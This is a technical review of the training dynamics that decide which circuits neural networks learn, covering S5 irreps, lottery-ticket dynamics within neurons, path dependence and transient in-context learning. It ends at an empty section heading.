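Here n is the dimension of the irrep ρ, and C is 1 if ρ is its own complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. The vector x encodes the group's identity element in the input, and rearranging its entries gives the encodings of the other elements. The matrix x̂[ρ] is the part of x that belongs to ρ, much like the strength of one frequency in the previous example. Its operator norm, ‖x̂[ρ]‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

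Experiments on group tasks normally use one-hot inputs, which give each group element its own input unit, set to 1 for that element and 0 for the others. With these inputs, x̂[ρ] is the identity matrix for every irrep, so its norm is 1. All the irreps of S5 are their own conjugates, so C is also 1, and the score reduces to 1/n^((k−1)/2). The last column of the table gives the share of the initial squared error that each irrep removes, which follows from its squared dimension.

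| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Score for k = 2 | Score for k = 4 | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Standard | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 13.4% |
| Standard-times-sign | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 13.4% |
| Five-dimensional (a) and (b) | 5 | 0.45 | 0.089 | 21.0% each |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 0.41 | 0.068 | 30.3% |

The penalty for dimension comes from the limit on a neuron's total weight norm. The utility multiplies k + 1 sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output. At a fixed norm, the matrix for each set shrinks like 1/√n as the dimension n grows, so the product shrinks like n^(−(k+1)/2). The utility also contains a factor of n, which partly offsets this and leaves n^(−(k−1)/2).

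If neurons start at the same size and align immediately, the time a neuron takes to become active is inversely proportional to the score. A neuron for the standard irrep would then take twice as long as one for the sign irrep when k = 2, and eight times as long when k = 4.

On S5, the sign irrep has the highest score and grows fastest, but it is the least useful irrep. It removes less than 1% of the error and cannot identify a permutation by itself. Its early lead also doesn't stop the other irreps from growing. Marchetti and colleagues trained with squared error, under which each irrep accounts for a separate part of the target, so a wide enough network eventually learns all of them. Their theorem therefore predicts the order in which a network learns the irreps. If a network stops after one or two, something else must keep the rest from growing, such as weight decay or the fading gradient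 of cross-entropy.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the effect of dimension on the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, whose group has a sign irrep and a two-dimensional one. For sequences of two, three, four and five elements, the two-dimensional irrep scores 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25, compared with 1 for the sign irrep. As predicted, the delay between learning the two irreps grew with the length of the sequence. However, the size of the initial weights also changed with the length, which could also have affected the delay. They suggest that the effect is too subtle for two-element sequences for Chughtai and colleagues to have detected it easily in their networks.

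The two four-dimensional irreps of S5 have the same score, because the score depends only on the dimension and the encoding. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply here, since it assumes that all scores differ. (It also assumes that the average has been subtracted from the encoding, but that affects only the trivial irrep.) The five- and six-dimensional irreps have scores that are not much lower, and Marchetti and colleagues note that networks tend to learn irreps of similar strength at the same time.

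The theorem also allows for very wide networks. On S5 with k = 2, the width that Marchetti and colleagues prove sufficient for an exact solution is 7,140 neurons, while the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed had 128. Narrower networks can still do well by finding partial solutions, but their training is often less stable.

### The lottery within a neuron

When several frequencies have the same score, the initial weights have to decide between them. He and colleagues worked out how this happens in a single neuron trained on addition modulo p. A random list of incoming weights is a mixture of waves at every frequency, and so is a random list of outgoing weights. At frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, the two waves are

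incoming: α cos(wj + φ), outgoing: β cos(wj + ψ),

where j is the number to which the weight belongs, α and β are the sizes of the waves, and φ and ψ are their phases.

The neuron adds its incoming weights for the numbers a and b and squares the result. This produces the product of cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), which contains a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The outgoing wave raises the score of the correct answer most when its own phase ψ equals 2φ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the neuron is from this. While the weights are small, the three quantities change approximately as follows:

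dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D.

A frequency with a small misalignment grows faster because cos D is close to 1. Larger waves in turn speed up both the growth and the alignment. If D exceeds 90 degrees (1.57 radians), cos D is negative and the waves shrink until the alignment improves. (He and colleagues print the last equation with a minus sign inside the brackets, but their separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

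Suppose two frequencies in one neuron both start with α = β = 1, in units of their tiny initial size, and have misalignments of 0.2 and 1.2 radians. The table shows how they change over one small step, chosen so that p times the initial size times the step length is 0.1.

| | Frequency A | Frequency B |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment at the start | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Growth factor cos D | 0.98 | 0.36 |
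| Incoming size α after the step | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Outgoing size β after the step | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Misalignment after the step | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Growth factor after the step | 0.99 | 0.74 |

B's alignment improves quickly, and both frequencies end up well aligned. But A is already larger, and larger waves grow faster, so B aligns too late to catch up. Solving the equations for later times shows that when A's outgoing wave has reached 100 times its initial size, B's has grown only about sevenfold.

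The initial size matters as much as the alignment. Doubling both waves makes everything happen twice as fast. In this example, B would have overtaken A if its waves had started only about 11% larger.

He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initialization determines which frequency dominates. In simulations where both size and misalignment varied, frequencies that started larger and less misaligned were larger after 10,000 steps.

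At this stage the frequencies do not affect one another. Each follows its own three equations, and one dominates only because it becomes large sooner.

The equations are for neurons that square their input, but ReLU neurons behave similarly. When He and colleagues started each ReLU neuron with a single frequency, it mostly kept that frequency, though a little power leaked into its multiples. The leak into the incoming weights falls with the square of the multiple. ReLU networks were also easier to train. In networks of squaring neurons, a few well-aligned neurons often outgrew the rest and dominated the output, as we would expect from the comparison of two and three factors.

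### The lottery on other groups

In June 2026, He and colleagues extended the result to every finite group. In a general group, an irrep's share of a neuron's weights is a matrix rather than a wave with a size and a phase. Let θ̂₁[ρ], θ̂₂[ρ] and ξ̂[ρ] be these matrices for the first input, the second input and the output. For squaring neurons with a small output, training increases the quantity

Ω = Σ n · tr(ξ̂[ρ]* θ̂₂[ρ] θ̂₁[ρ]),

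where the sum runs over all irreps except the trivial one, n is the dimension of ρ, tr is the trace and the star stands for the conjugate transpose. Each of the three weight vectors has a fixed length in this model, so one irrep can grow only if others shrink.

They proved that a neuron with random initial weights ends with a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if the two differ) with probability 1. They first found all the points where training could come to rest, then showed that every point without this single-irrep form is either unstable or reachable only from a set of initial weights that has probability zero.

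The surviving matrices also have rank one, so each can be written as a column vector times a row vector. The neuron's responses to inputs x and y are then b·ρ(x)u and u·ρ(y)b′, with the same direction u in both. Wu and colleagues found this form in trained ReLU networks. But the theorem allows b and b′ to be any vectors, not just members of a ρ-set, and does not require different neurons to share u, so it does not explain why the networks use cosets.

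For commutative groups, He and colleagues also studied the case where the phases start out aligned. The irrep with the largest initial size then wins, even if its lead is small. Their formula for a sufficient training time contains the logarithm of the lead, so a 1% lead takes only about 50% longer than a 10% lead to become a tenfold lead.

The proofs cover only these two cases, equal sizes with different phases and equal phases with different sizes. When sizes and phases are both random, symmetry still gives every irrep of a commutative group the same chance. He and colleagues leave open how often neurons end up on each irrep for groups with multidimensional irreps.

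### From single neurons to whole networks

The results for networks and for neurons seem to conflict. According to Marchetti and colleagues, a network learns low-dimensional irreps first. But when He and colleagues trained a wide network on S4, the permutations of four objects, more neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps than low-dimensional ones, even though a neuron can reach a higher Ω with a low-dimensional irrep.

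He and colleagues attribute the result to the initial weights. A random weight vector contains more of a high-dimensional irrep, because the squared size of an irrep's matrix is proportional to the irrep's dimension. Training then amplifies this advantage.

The initial weights can matter more than the score because training moves a neuron's weights toward a nearby local maximum of the utility, even if it isn't the highest, and every irrep has one. Suppose two irreps offer utilities of 1 and 0.5, and a neuron has all its weight on the second. Moving 1% of its squared weight norm to the first adds 0.001 to the utility from that irrep but takes 0.0075 from the other, so training moves the weight back. Kunin and colleagues state that the utility for modular addition has no local maximum other than the strongest frequency, but the same calculation applies there, so this cannot be right. The networks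 trained on S4 also ended with neurons on irreps of several dimensions.

The two findings are compatible because the score affects how soon the neurons for an irrep become active, while the initial weights determine how many neurons that irrep has.

| What is predicted | Prediction | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Irreps in one neuron | One, plus its conjugate | Proved for all finite groups |
| Which irrep a neuron learns | The one with the best initial size and alignment | Proved for equal sizes (modular addition) or aligned phases (commutative groups) |
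| Neurons per irrep | Equal numbers on average | Proved for commutative groups without self-conjugate irreps; false on S4 |
| Order of learning in the network | Highest score first | Derived for distinct scores and tiny initial weights |
| Irreps left at the end under weight decay | None | – |

The last row matters most for repeated runs. If each neuron settled on its frequency independently, a wide network would nearly always contain every available frequency. With 512 neurons and the 56 frequencies available modulo 113, a given frequency would be missing from only about one network in 10,000. This prediction fits the perceptrons with one hidden layer that McCracken and colleagues trained, but not the networks of Yip and colleagues, which usually had only three to five main frequencies.

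A trainable embedding might explain some of the difference. All the neurons share it, so a frequency that grows in the embedding strengthens the signal to every neuron. The separate lotteries among frequencies in each neuron could then become one lottery for the whole network. The theorems do not cover this case because they assume each neuron has its own incoming weights.

The model also fails to predict the outcome on S5. Swapping a neuron's matrices for the two four-dimensional irreps changes neither Ω nor the probability of the initial weights, so the neuron is equally likely to end on either irrep. A network with 128 independent neurons would almost certainly contain both. But in all 20 of Jeong and colleagues' runs, the network ended on the same one. Something outside the model must determine which irrep the network learns, perhaps the ReLU neurons, weight decay or missing training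 pairs.

### How far the theorems reach

All these theorems concern two-layer networks with polynomial activations such as squaring, trained on every possible input by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. None includes weight decay or an optimizer such as Adam. He and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with an approximation that is accurate for a limited time when the network's output is small, but their theorem describes where training ends up in the long run.

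Some of these assumptions seem to matter less than others. Marchetti and colleagues tried several activation functions on modular addition, and ReLU networks learned the frequencies in a similar order to the polynomial networks. But tanh networks with two inputs learned several frequencies at roughly the same time. In the theory, the network multiplies the two inputs using the activation function's squared term, which tanh lacks near zero.

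Training on all inputs at every step is a stronger restriction, because the order of the data then has no effect and the initialization alone determines the outcome. In Yang and Park's transformer experiments, however, whether a run generalized well depended on the combination of initialization and data order.

Training on all inputs also rules out grokking, because there are no unseen pairs for a network that memorizes to get wrong. He and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on addition modulo 23, with 75% of the pairs for training and strong weight decay. The network first learned pairs whose reverse was also in the training set, such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3. By about step 1,000 it answered these correctly, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had fallen to zero. It then memorized those other pairs. Because its design treats a + b and b + a alike, it also answered a test pair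 correctly if the reverse was in the training set, but it failed on all other test pairs.

Memorization came first in this run, as it would if gradient descent could build it faster, but the general mechanism was growing at the same time. By step 2,200, when memorization ended, single frequencies had begun to stand out in individual neurons, alongside weaker frequencies that fitted the training set but did not generalize. The leading frequency in each neuron then kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, the remaining cleanup was slow and almost entirely due to weight decay.

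## The view that early learning shapes what comes later

The growth models above assume that circuits compete but develop separately from random weights. But a new circuit can also build on parts of an older one, or fail to form because an older one already performs the same function. The finished circuit would then depend on the order in which training built its parts.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call path dependence high when a slightly different training run could produce a model that generalizes very differently. Their main claim is that if path dependence is low, researchers could predict which of two finished circuits training is more likely to produce by comparing them on a fixed measure, such as the number of connections. If it is high, no such measure would be enough, and researchers would have to work out which circuits form in the first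 tenth of training, then which form in the next tenth given the ones already there, and so on to the end. The weight norm, the margin and the learning coefficient λ all describe a finished circuit, so researchers could not use them to predict the outcome in that case.

Path dependence could be high for several reasons. A circuit that forms early can remove the error that would have trained an alternative. A circuit with several steps in series is also hard to build if no single step is useful by itself, so it may form only where earlier learning has supplied some of the steps. On the other hand, late transitions like grokking can wipe out early circuits, and paths of low loss may connect solutions that look very different. Hebbar and Hubinger describe what to expect at the two extremes:

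| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits from early training | Stay in use until the end | Often give way to new ones |
| Repeated runs | Small changes in training lead to different circuits | Runs end with much the same circuits |
| Inspecting the network halfway | Predicts its final properties well | Can be out of date by the end |
| Intervening early | Can have lasting effects | Effects tend to disappear |

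The difference matters most for inputs unlike the training data. In the essay's example, researchers can confirm that a question-answering system honestly reports what it knows, but only while it is simple enough to inspect. This honesty would probably survive as the system became more capable if path dependence were high, but a late reorganization could remove it if path dependence were low. A drawback of high path dependence is that two laboratories with slightly different training procedures could end up with systems that generalize differently.

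Hebbar and Hubinger did not claim to know which extreme is closer to the truth. They grouped these properties because they suspected, without proof, that the properties are correlated. They also proposed the simpler questions of how well the network halfway through training predicts the final one, and how well one run predicts another. In the discussion of the essay, one reader argued that the answer probably depends on the training procedure. Another pointed out that language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads at about the same point in training, which suggests low path dependence. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever followed it.

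### In-context learning that appears and then fades

The best-studied test case also centers on induction heads. A transformer sees pictures paired with labels, then must label another picture. If the context contains a picture of the same kind, the network can copy that picture's label (in-context learning). If each kind of picture keeps the same label throughout training, the network can also store the labels in its weights (in-weights learning).

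Networks that can use either in-context learning or stored answers often start with in-context learning and gradually switch to stored answers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) examines this pattern in another setting. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park et al. (2025) explain the switch as a competition among algorithms, whose winner depends on context length and the amount of training. Competition can explain why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears at all if it eventually loses.

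Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers and examined their inner workings. The transformers had two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward layers. Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image, the query. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the query, usually in a different person's handwriting. There were 12,800 characters, with 20 images of each, and every character kept its label throughout training.

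Since both strategies give the right answer on this data, Singh and colleagues needed out-of-distribution tests to tell them apart:

| Test | What the context contains | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The query's character, with the two labels replaced by 0 and 1 | Reading the label from the context |
| In-weights | Neither the query's character nor its label | Recalling the label from memory |
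| Hybrid | The query's label, next to a different character | Recalling the label and finding it in the context |
| Flip | The query's character, with the two labels swapped | No single right answer: the choice shows which strategy dominates |

In-context learning appeared early and dominated for a while. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network used a mixture of strategies, and then in-context learning disappeared. A hybrid strategy replaced it, rather than pure memory. The network had learned which label belonged to each character but could produce that label only by copying it from the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the context, the network produced it only 0.08% of the time, against 0.008% by chance. When the right label was present but next to the wrong character, the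 network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

### How two strategies share a layer

In the last step of both strategies, second-layer heads attend from the query to one of the labels and copy it to the output. The strategies differ in what the first layer has written at each label's position.

In in-context learning, heads in the first layer copy information about each image to the label that follows it. The second layer can then find the label whose image resembles the query. In the hybrid, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think this converts the label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer can compare with the query in the same way. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, and the flip test pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When the query is X, in-context learning produces 25 and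 the hybrid produces 24.

To check that the second layer is shared, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different stages of the same run. They first replaced the second layer in every saved version of the network with the one from the end of training. In-context learning still rose and faded as before, apart from an initial flat period, so changes in the second layer could not have caused the switch. When they instead kept the first layer from a given point in training and paired it with later versions of the second layer, the network's strategy stayed almost the same.

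Sharing a layer also lets one strategy help the other. Singh and colleagues trained new networks on data in which the labels changed from one input to the next, so only in-context learning could work. These networks got stuck for a long time, even though in-context learning had appeared quickly on the original data. Networks given the second layer of a finished hybrid network learned rapidly.

That layer came from a network that had itself used in-context learning earlier, which might have explained the benefit. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve, and tried second layers taken from different stages of its training. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences allowed a new network to learn in context, but earlier and later ones did not. The early ones had presumably not yet developed the necessary matching, and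 Singh and colleagues suggest that the later ones had become too specialized.

In-context learning appears in ordinary training because the slowly developing hybrid helps build a second layer that in-context learning can use, and because the first-layer part of in-context learning forms faster than the hybrid's. A fully formed hybrid prevents in-context learning from developing. When Singh and colleagues trained a network only on hybrid data and then switched it to the original data, in-context learning appeared briefly if they switched early and never appeared if they switched late.

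The experiments show that one strategy can affect another, but they do not show high path dependence in the final result. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from copying image information to the labels, in-context learning never appeared, yet the hybrid strategy developed in much the same way. When they disabled the three first-layer heads that had carried in-context learning and trained again from the same initialization, other heads took over after a short delay. Different initializations changed the timing but not the order of events. On the essay's two questions, one run predicted another well, but the halfway point of a run predicted its final strategy badly. Both answers fit low path dependence, although the second layer carried over when the network switched strategies.

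It is not always so clear which strategy the network ends up using. In-context learning faded and then returned in a version of the network that had ordinary neurons as well as attention heads and was trained on only five images per character.

### Making in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues summarized their explanation in a small mathematical model. Each strategy needs three parts, which the model represents as vectors. Two of these, b and c, are shared, while a belongs only to in-context learning and d only to the hybrid. Gradient descent minimizes

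(E_context + μ) × E_hybrid + competition penalty.

E_context measures how far the product of a, b and c is from its correct value, and E_hybrid does the same for d, b and c. The penalty grows when a and d are both large, since the first layer cannot easily support both strategies. If μ = 0, perfecting either strategy brings the main term to zero. If μ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves an error of μ × E_hybrid, so training continues to improve the hybrid. The hybrid takes longer to learn because the vector d has 160 entries, compared with 20 for each of the others. In simulations with μ = 0.1, in-context learning appeared first and then faded, whereas with μ = 0 it stayed.

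If the model is right, in-context learning should last once its long-run disadvantage is removed. On the original data, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid compares the query with a fixed label. Singh and colleagues therefore put the query's exact image into the context. Each character still had 20 images, so the hybrid was no harder to learn than before, but in-context learning now lasted.

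The same effect appeared in 12-layer transformers with eight labeled images in each context, where in-context learning showed no sign of declining with the change. This result is less decisive, because in-context learning had only partly faded without the change by the end of the runs.

### Predicting the strategy from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same rise and fall by treating the network as a Bayesian learner that divides its confidence between two strategies. One strategy is to memorize the training tasks and infer which one the current input comes from. The other, which generalizes, is to assume that the task could be any from the wider distribution that produced the training tasks. This explanation does not refer to circuits or the order in which they form. They studied three kinds of problem: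 estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classifying items from labeled examples.

After N steps of training on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C, where C = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is the generalizing strategy's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing strategy's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each complexity by using several standard programs to compress the code and data the strategy needs, then using the size of the smallest file. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorizing.

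Early in training, the complexity penalty C dominates and favors generalizing. Memorizing has the lower loss, so evidence for it accumulates and eventually outweighs the penalty. This resembles the free-energy trade-off between loss and λ, except that the penalty stays fixed during training and the evidence grows more slowly than N. The table uses invented values: α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and C = 10.

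| Training steps N | Log odds η | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 6,400 | −2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 14,400 | 2 | 88% |
| 40,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The two strategies have equal weight at

N* = (C / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list of tasks takes more data to store, which raises C, and it shrinks ΔL, the loss advantage of memorizing. If C doubled to 20 and ΔL halved to 0.05, N* would rise from 10,000 to 160,000. The formula predicts that the time until generalization fades grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues broadly confirmed this.

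The formula has only three free parameters, α, β and γ, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs. The fitted formula also predicted how networks behaved at combinations of N and D that were not used for fitting. Across 72 sets of results with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, the average R² was 0.97 for regression. For classification, the formula and the network agreed 92% of the time on average, and for the urn problem their rank correlation averaged 0.97.

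However, the parameters depend on the network and the problem. For example, β falls as the network gets wider, so wider networks memorize more readily. The formula also takes both strategies as given and applies only after an initial period in which simpler strategies drop out. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on sequences from the training tasks and left new tasks, where path dependence would matter most, for later work.

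Networks followed the predicted course more closely when the learning rate decreased over time, so Wurgaft and colleagues used a decreasing rate to measure when generalization faded. Even then, the last two measured transitions came later than predicted. The formula has no term for the learning rate, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for this deviation.

### Where the two explanations disagree

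The success of the identical-image experiment does not help to choose between the explanations. Putting the query's own image in the context improves in-context learning and so removes the loss advantage of its rival. As ΔL approaches zero, N* becomes infinite, so the formula also predicts that in-context learning will last. The explanations disagree about experiments that change how circuits form while leaving the loss and complexity of the finished strategies alone:

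| Experiment | Prediction if circuits affect one another's growth | Prediction from loss and complexity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Make the hybrid useless on the training data | In-context learning forms more slowly | No delay, since its rival is gone |
| Supply a ready-made second layer | In-context learning forms faster | No effect |
| Slow the learning of only one circuit | The other circuit wins more often | No effect |
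| Repeat a run with different seeds where the strategies are evenly matched | Some runs adopt one strategy, some the other | Every run mixes both |

Singh and colleagues' experiments are evidence that circuits interact in the first two cases. But both cases concern how in-context learning forms, which may happen before Wurgaft and colleagues' formula applies.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, provide evidence on the other two. Reddy also co-wrote the paper with Wurgaft. They used a task from Park et al. in which a two-layer transformer predicts sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The network can generalize by using an induction head to count which states followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it can memorize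 all K chains, identify which one produced the sequence, and recall its probabilities.

Networks memorized from the start with fewer than about 94 chains, but first learned to generalize with more. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. If the network's prediction is a weighted average of two circuits' predictions, each circuit's gradient is multiplied by its weight in the average. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this factor is nine times larger for the circuit with the larger weight. A circuit with a small early lead can therefore win even if the other would eventually have been more accurate.

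To test this, they reduced the gradient for one part of the generalizing circuit, the first-layer attention to the previous state. The network's design and the data stayed the same, so the finished strategies had the same losses and complexities as before, but the threshold roughly doubled. Refitting α, β and γ might describe the new threshold, but the formula could not have predicted it from loss and complexity.

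Gibson and colleagues also trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 chains. Some formed the generalizing circuit early and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. The output of Wurgaft and colleagues' formula changes steeply near the point of equal odds, so small differences between runs could have large effects there. But the formula has no term for the seed, so it assigns all 64 networks the same mixture.

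This is the clearest evidence that early learning can determine which circuit a network has at a given time, though it may not determine which one the network ends up with. Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains generalized for a while and then memorized, because memorizing reaches a lower loss. So with enough further training, both groups of seeds should end up memorizing.

The time until generalization faded grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², which implies a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which generalization should last indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to the network's limited capacity. When they made the final stage of a simplified memorizing circuit shallower, or its internal summary of the sequence smaller, it could store fewer chains. Wurgaft and colleagues expect memorization to replace generalization eventually unless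 its loss advantage vanishes, though this could take an extremely long time. Distinguishing between these explanations would require very long training runs on more than 7,000 chains.

### Fading without circuits

In-context learning can also rise and fade in models that cannot form new circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied linear regression from examples using models whose internal features stay fixed, so training changes only how the model combines them. The squared error of such a model has no separate minima where training could get stuck, and the model has no early circuit that a later one could reuse.

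These models learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Suppose again that the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3, and a new input's examples have a slope of 2.5. The model first predicts with the average training slope, 2. It then learns to multiply each example's x by its y and average the results, which gives an estimate near 2.5. Later it learns more complicated combinations that pull the estimate toward the nearest stored slope, 3. The generalizing rule is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing one. In one experiment, the error on new tasks was lowest after roughly a million training inputs and began to rise after about ten million.

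The rise and fall of in-context learning by itself is therefore not evidence of path dependence. Singh and colleagues' weight-swapping experiments are still good evidence that two strategies share parts in the network they studied, but other networks can show the same rise and fall for a different reason.

Turnbull and Simon also tested their explanation on 12-layer transformers, which do learn new features. They used three lists of 256 tasks with the same average and spread in every direction but different kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. Networks trained on the ordinary list were the first to memorize. Those trained on a list with 30% of its kurtosis generalized for longer, and those trained on a list with zero kurtosis generalized until the end of the run. The number of tasks alone therefore does not determine when a network memorizes. Lists of equal length should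 compress to similar sizes, so the complexity measure of Wurgaft and colleagues would probably not reflect this difference. A measure of how hard the stored tasks are to learn might reflect it.

### Direct tests of training history

A more direct way to test for path dependence is to give two networks different histories and then train them identically. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did this with 20 pairs of small image networks. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

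In 16 of the pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal activity still differed by an average of 0.139, on a scale where 0 means identical activity apart from rotation and overall size, and the two networks disagreed on about 3% of test images. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the difference in activity was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of identical training and showed no sign of disappearing.

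Despite these differences, the two histories gave practically the same accuracy when Mutlu trained a new output layer on each network's internal activity, provided that there were 500 labeled examples per digit. The measure compares patterns of activity, not circuits, so two networks could score as different while using the same algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same history but a different order of examples would be a useful baseline for judging how much of the difference comes from the order of the digits in particular.

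Part of the effect may come from neurons that stop learning. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so later training cannot easily reactivate it. Mutlu replaced ReLU with a version that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. After 50,000 steps, the average difference was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU at the same learning rate. The difference was smaller with this version in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

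*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a similar test on language models trained to prefer some answers over others. A setting called β controls how strongly this training ties a model to its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 scored an average of 0.29 on a measure of logical ability. Models that first trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training first at β = 0.02 from that of the extra training.

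*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) describes experiments in which small transformers learned to retrieve items from their input with the help of a built-in bias toward certain positions. The networks learned to work without the bias if it faded gradually to zero during training, but they could come to depend on it permanently if it stayed available. Neither switching it off abruptly nor, as a control for extra training, training longer without it had the same effect as the gradual fade. On in-context linear regression, however, networks could learn the task with the bias off from the start.

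## Which representation wins in repeated runs on permutation groups

Researchers can list the possible circuits for S5 in advance. Each of the five faithful irreps could do the task alone, and a network could also combine irreps. For most tasks, researchers discover the possible circuits only by reverse-engineering trained networks. S5 is therefore the sharpest test of the five explanations, because each has to account for both the circuits that training produces and the possible circuits that it doesn't.

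### What 50 runs learned

Chughtai and colleagues trained one network design from 50 seeds and compared each network's scores with the traces that each irrep would give. They counted an irrep as learned if its traces had a cosine similarity above 0.005 with the network's scores. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. Standard-times-sign and the two five-dimensional irreps appeared less often, at about equal rates, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Networks most often learned two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some learned more.

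The networks consistently learned the sign irrep first. After that, they tended to learn lower-dimensional irreps before higher-dimensional ones, though not in strict order. In the network analyzed in detail, the sign irrep appeared at about epoch 250 and the standard irrep at about epoch 50,000. In a separate set of four runs, two networks learned sign and then standard. A third learned those two and then a five-dimensional irrep, and the fourth learned sign, standard-times-sign, standard and a five-dimensional irrep, in that order. Some networks kept adding irreps after they had begun to generalize, so the number of irreps found also depends on when in training they are counted.

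Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to use irreps of at most four dimensions, with an arbitrary choice between the two four-dimensional ones. Instead, five-dimensional irreps were common, and networks used the standard irrep more often than standard-times-sign, even though standard-times-sign performs better for the same weight norm, with a margin of 3 compared with 2.

The preference is less puzzling in a network that has already learned the sign irrep. Adding the sign irrep raises the standard irrep's margin to 3, the same as that of standard-times-sign. Standard-times-sign gains nothing, because some of its closest wrong answers differ from the right one by a rotation of three objects, which is an even permutation, so the sign irrep has the same value on both. The sign irrep therefore removes the standard irrep's disadvantage but does not give it an advantage.

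### A destination computed before training

Jeong and colleagues asked whether the task alone fixes where training will end. In their network, an embedding assigns a vector to each of the 120 permutations. Any one coordinate of these vectors, read across all the permutations, is a list of 120 numbers and so a point in a 120-dimensional space. Each irrep occupies its own part of this space, and a projector is a matrix that keeps one part and removes the rest. For an irrep of dimension d with trace χ, the entry of the projector in row x and column y is

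(d/120) · χ(xy⁻¹).

For the sign irrep, the projector's entry for x and y is s(x)s(y)/120, where s is the sign. The projector therefore keeps only the part of a list proportional to the list of signs. For the standard irrep, the entry is (F − 1)/30, where F is the number of objects that xy⁻¹ leaves in place. Each of the 120 diagonal entries is then 4/30, and they add up to 16, the number of dimensions the irrep occupies.

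Their theorem uses a symmetry of the multiplication table. Combining the first input with a fixed permutation g on the left, and the second with a fixed permutation h on the right, turns the answer ab into g(ab)h. This relabels the table but does not change the task. Jeong and colleagues proved that a projector is compatible with all such relabelings only if it keeps some irreps whole and removes the others whole. The proof has three steps:

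1. A projector that commutes with every relabeling on the right must be a weighted sum of relabelings on the left.
2. If it also commutes with every relabeling on the left, its weights can differ only between irreps, not within one.
3. Applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the weight of each irrep must be 0 or 1.

On S5 this reduces infinitely many subspaces to 2⁷ = 128. Jeong and colleagues then require the chosen irreps to be faithful as a set, which excludes only the four sets with no irreps other than trivial and sign. The remaining 124 include every combination that Chughtai and colleagues found. Jeong and colleagues then keep only the two sets with the fewest dimensions, the standard irrep alone and standard-times-sign alone. They call each one a minimal right subspace.

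Most of the narrowing therefore comes from the preference for the smallest set, and the theorem does not show that training tends to find that set. On other groups, training sometimes finds a larger one. The group A5, which consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects, has two faithful irreps of dimension three. Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers on A5, but one learned only the four-dimensional irrep. They also trained four simpler networks, which all learned the four-dimensional irrep alongside smaller or larger ones.

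### Giving the network the subspace and taking it away

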